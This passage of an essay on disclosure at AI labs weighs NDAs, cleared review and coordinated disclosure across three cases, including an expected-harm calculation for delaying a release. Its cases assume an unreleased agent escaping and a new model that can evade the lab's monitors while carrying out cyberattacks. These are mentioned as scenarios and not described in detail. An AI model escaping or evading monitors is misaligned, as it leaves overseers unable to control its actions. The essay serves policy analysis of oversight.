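The NDA approach works badly in this case. Waiting for three competitors to sign agreements would leave all of them exposed, and the lab would have little reason to hurry once its own copy was safe. Cleared review is better but still slow, and vetted staff at the other labs can't repair software that volunteers maintain. Coordinated disclosure reaches the right people, first the maintainers and then the other labs through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. With a coordinator, competitors also don't have to exchange private messages.

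Confidentiality still limits what goes into the report. The maintainers need to know how to reproduce the flaw, but not that an unreleased model found it or what the model was doing at the time. The engineer found the flaw at work, and so also needs permission to report it. A lab should give its security team standing permission to report flaws in other people's software, so that nobody has to wait two days for an answer.

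A manager might refuse because the report would reveal that one of the lab's agents had escaped. Asking CERT/CC to leave out the lab's name would mostly address that concern. If the manager still refuses, the likely reason is embarrassment, and the engineer should appeal the same day.

#### The evaluator's question

A contracted evaluator is reviewing how the lab monitors a released model, and the contract covers only that model. Over coffee, the evaluator asks an engineer why a week of monitoring records is missing, and whether the same thing has happened with the model's unreleased successor.

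The engineer can answer the part about the missing week if they are on the list of staff who may talk to the evaluator. They shouldn't answer the part about the successor, even to say "No, that one's fine." If they would say that whenever it was true, declining to answer would mean there was a problem. METR's advice about standard responses applies here. The engineer should say that they can't discuss unreleased models, suggest that the evaluator send the question to the lab's official contact, and tell the contact about it that day.

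Under both an NDA and cleared review, the evaluator has to show why the lab should answer, whereas Charnock and colleagues would make the lab show why it shouldn't. Their rule is better for an assessment that the public will rely on, because an evaluator can't always prove that a question matters before hearing the answer. Coordinated disclosure is less useful, since the evaluator may be unable to fix the gap. If the lab refuses, the evaluator should be able to publish the refusal, as Transluce can.

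Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may accidentally reveal out-of-scope information when they talk to evaluators. If the engineer has already let an answer slip, they should report it, and the lab should use the report to improve its training. An engineer who is the official contact has a stronger claim to permission, as Korbak did, but should still get the limits in writing from the lab.

#### The release in three days

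Three days before a new model's release, a safety researcher finds signs that it can evade the lab's monitors when it carries out cyberattacks. The researcher wants a specialist to check the result, but the manager refuses, saying the team has already tested for this.

The manager could be right. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm. The specialist's check gives the right answer nine times in ten, but it delays the release by two days, a loss of 2 units. If the specialist reports a danger, the lab loses another 10 units fixing it. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is 5 units without the check and 4.3 with it, so the check is narrowly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the chance of danger falls below about 8%.

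The researcher should ask for the reason in writing and appeal at once. They should also report the danger separately from the request to consult. At OpenAI, Compliance is supposed to check whether decision-makers have sufficient information, so the researcher should tell it that they are deciding without the one test that could settle the question. But OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for safety concerns, and even the 30 days it sets for misconduct concerns would be too long here. The researcher therefore also has to tell someone with the power to delay the release. On the same day, they can ask an expert an abstract question and speak to an independent lawyer.

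If the appeal succeeds, a specialist already under an agreement can spend the second day on the test. If it fails, an NDA offers no further option. Cleared review allows more appeals, but the information stays secret during them. Coordinated disclosure would eventually warn the people at risk, but its usual deadlines are far longer than three days, and an employee doesn't have an outside finder's freedom to publish.

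The researcher still has no right to send the test results to an academic friend on the last evening. If they have reasonable grounds to believe that the release would be dangerous or break the law, they can go to a regulator or another recipient to whom the law protects disclosures, and OpenAI's policy lets its staff do so without warning the company. The regulator may not act before the release, but it could still act afterwards, and a lab can usually withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. Nobody can take back published weights, so if the lab is about to publish them, the researcher should contact the regulator on the first day instead of waiting for the appeal.
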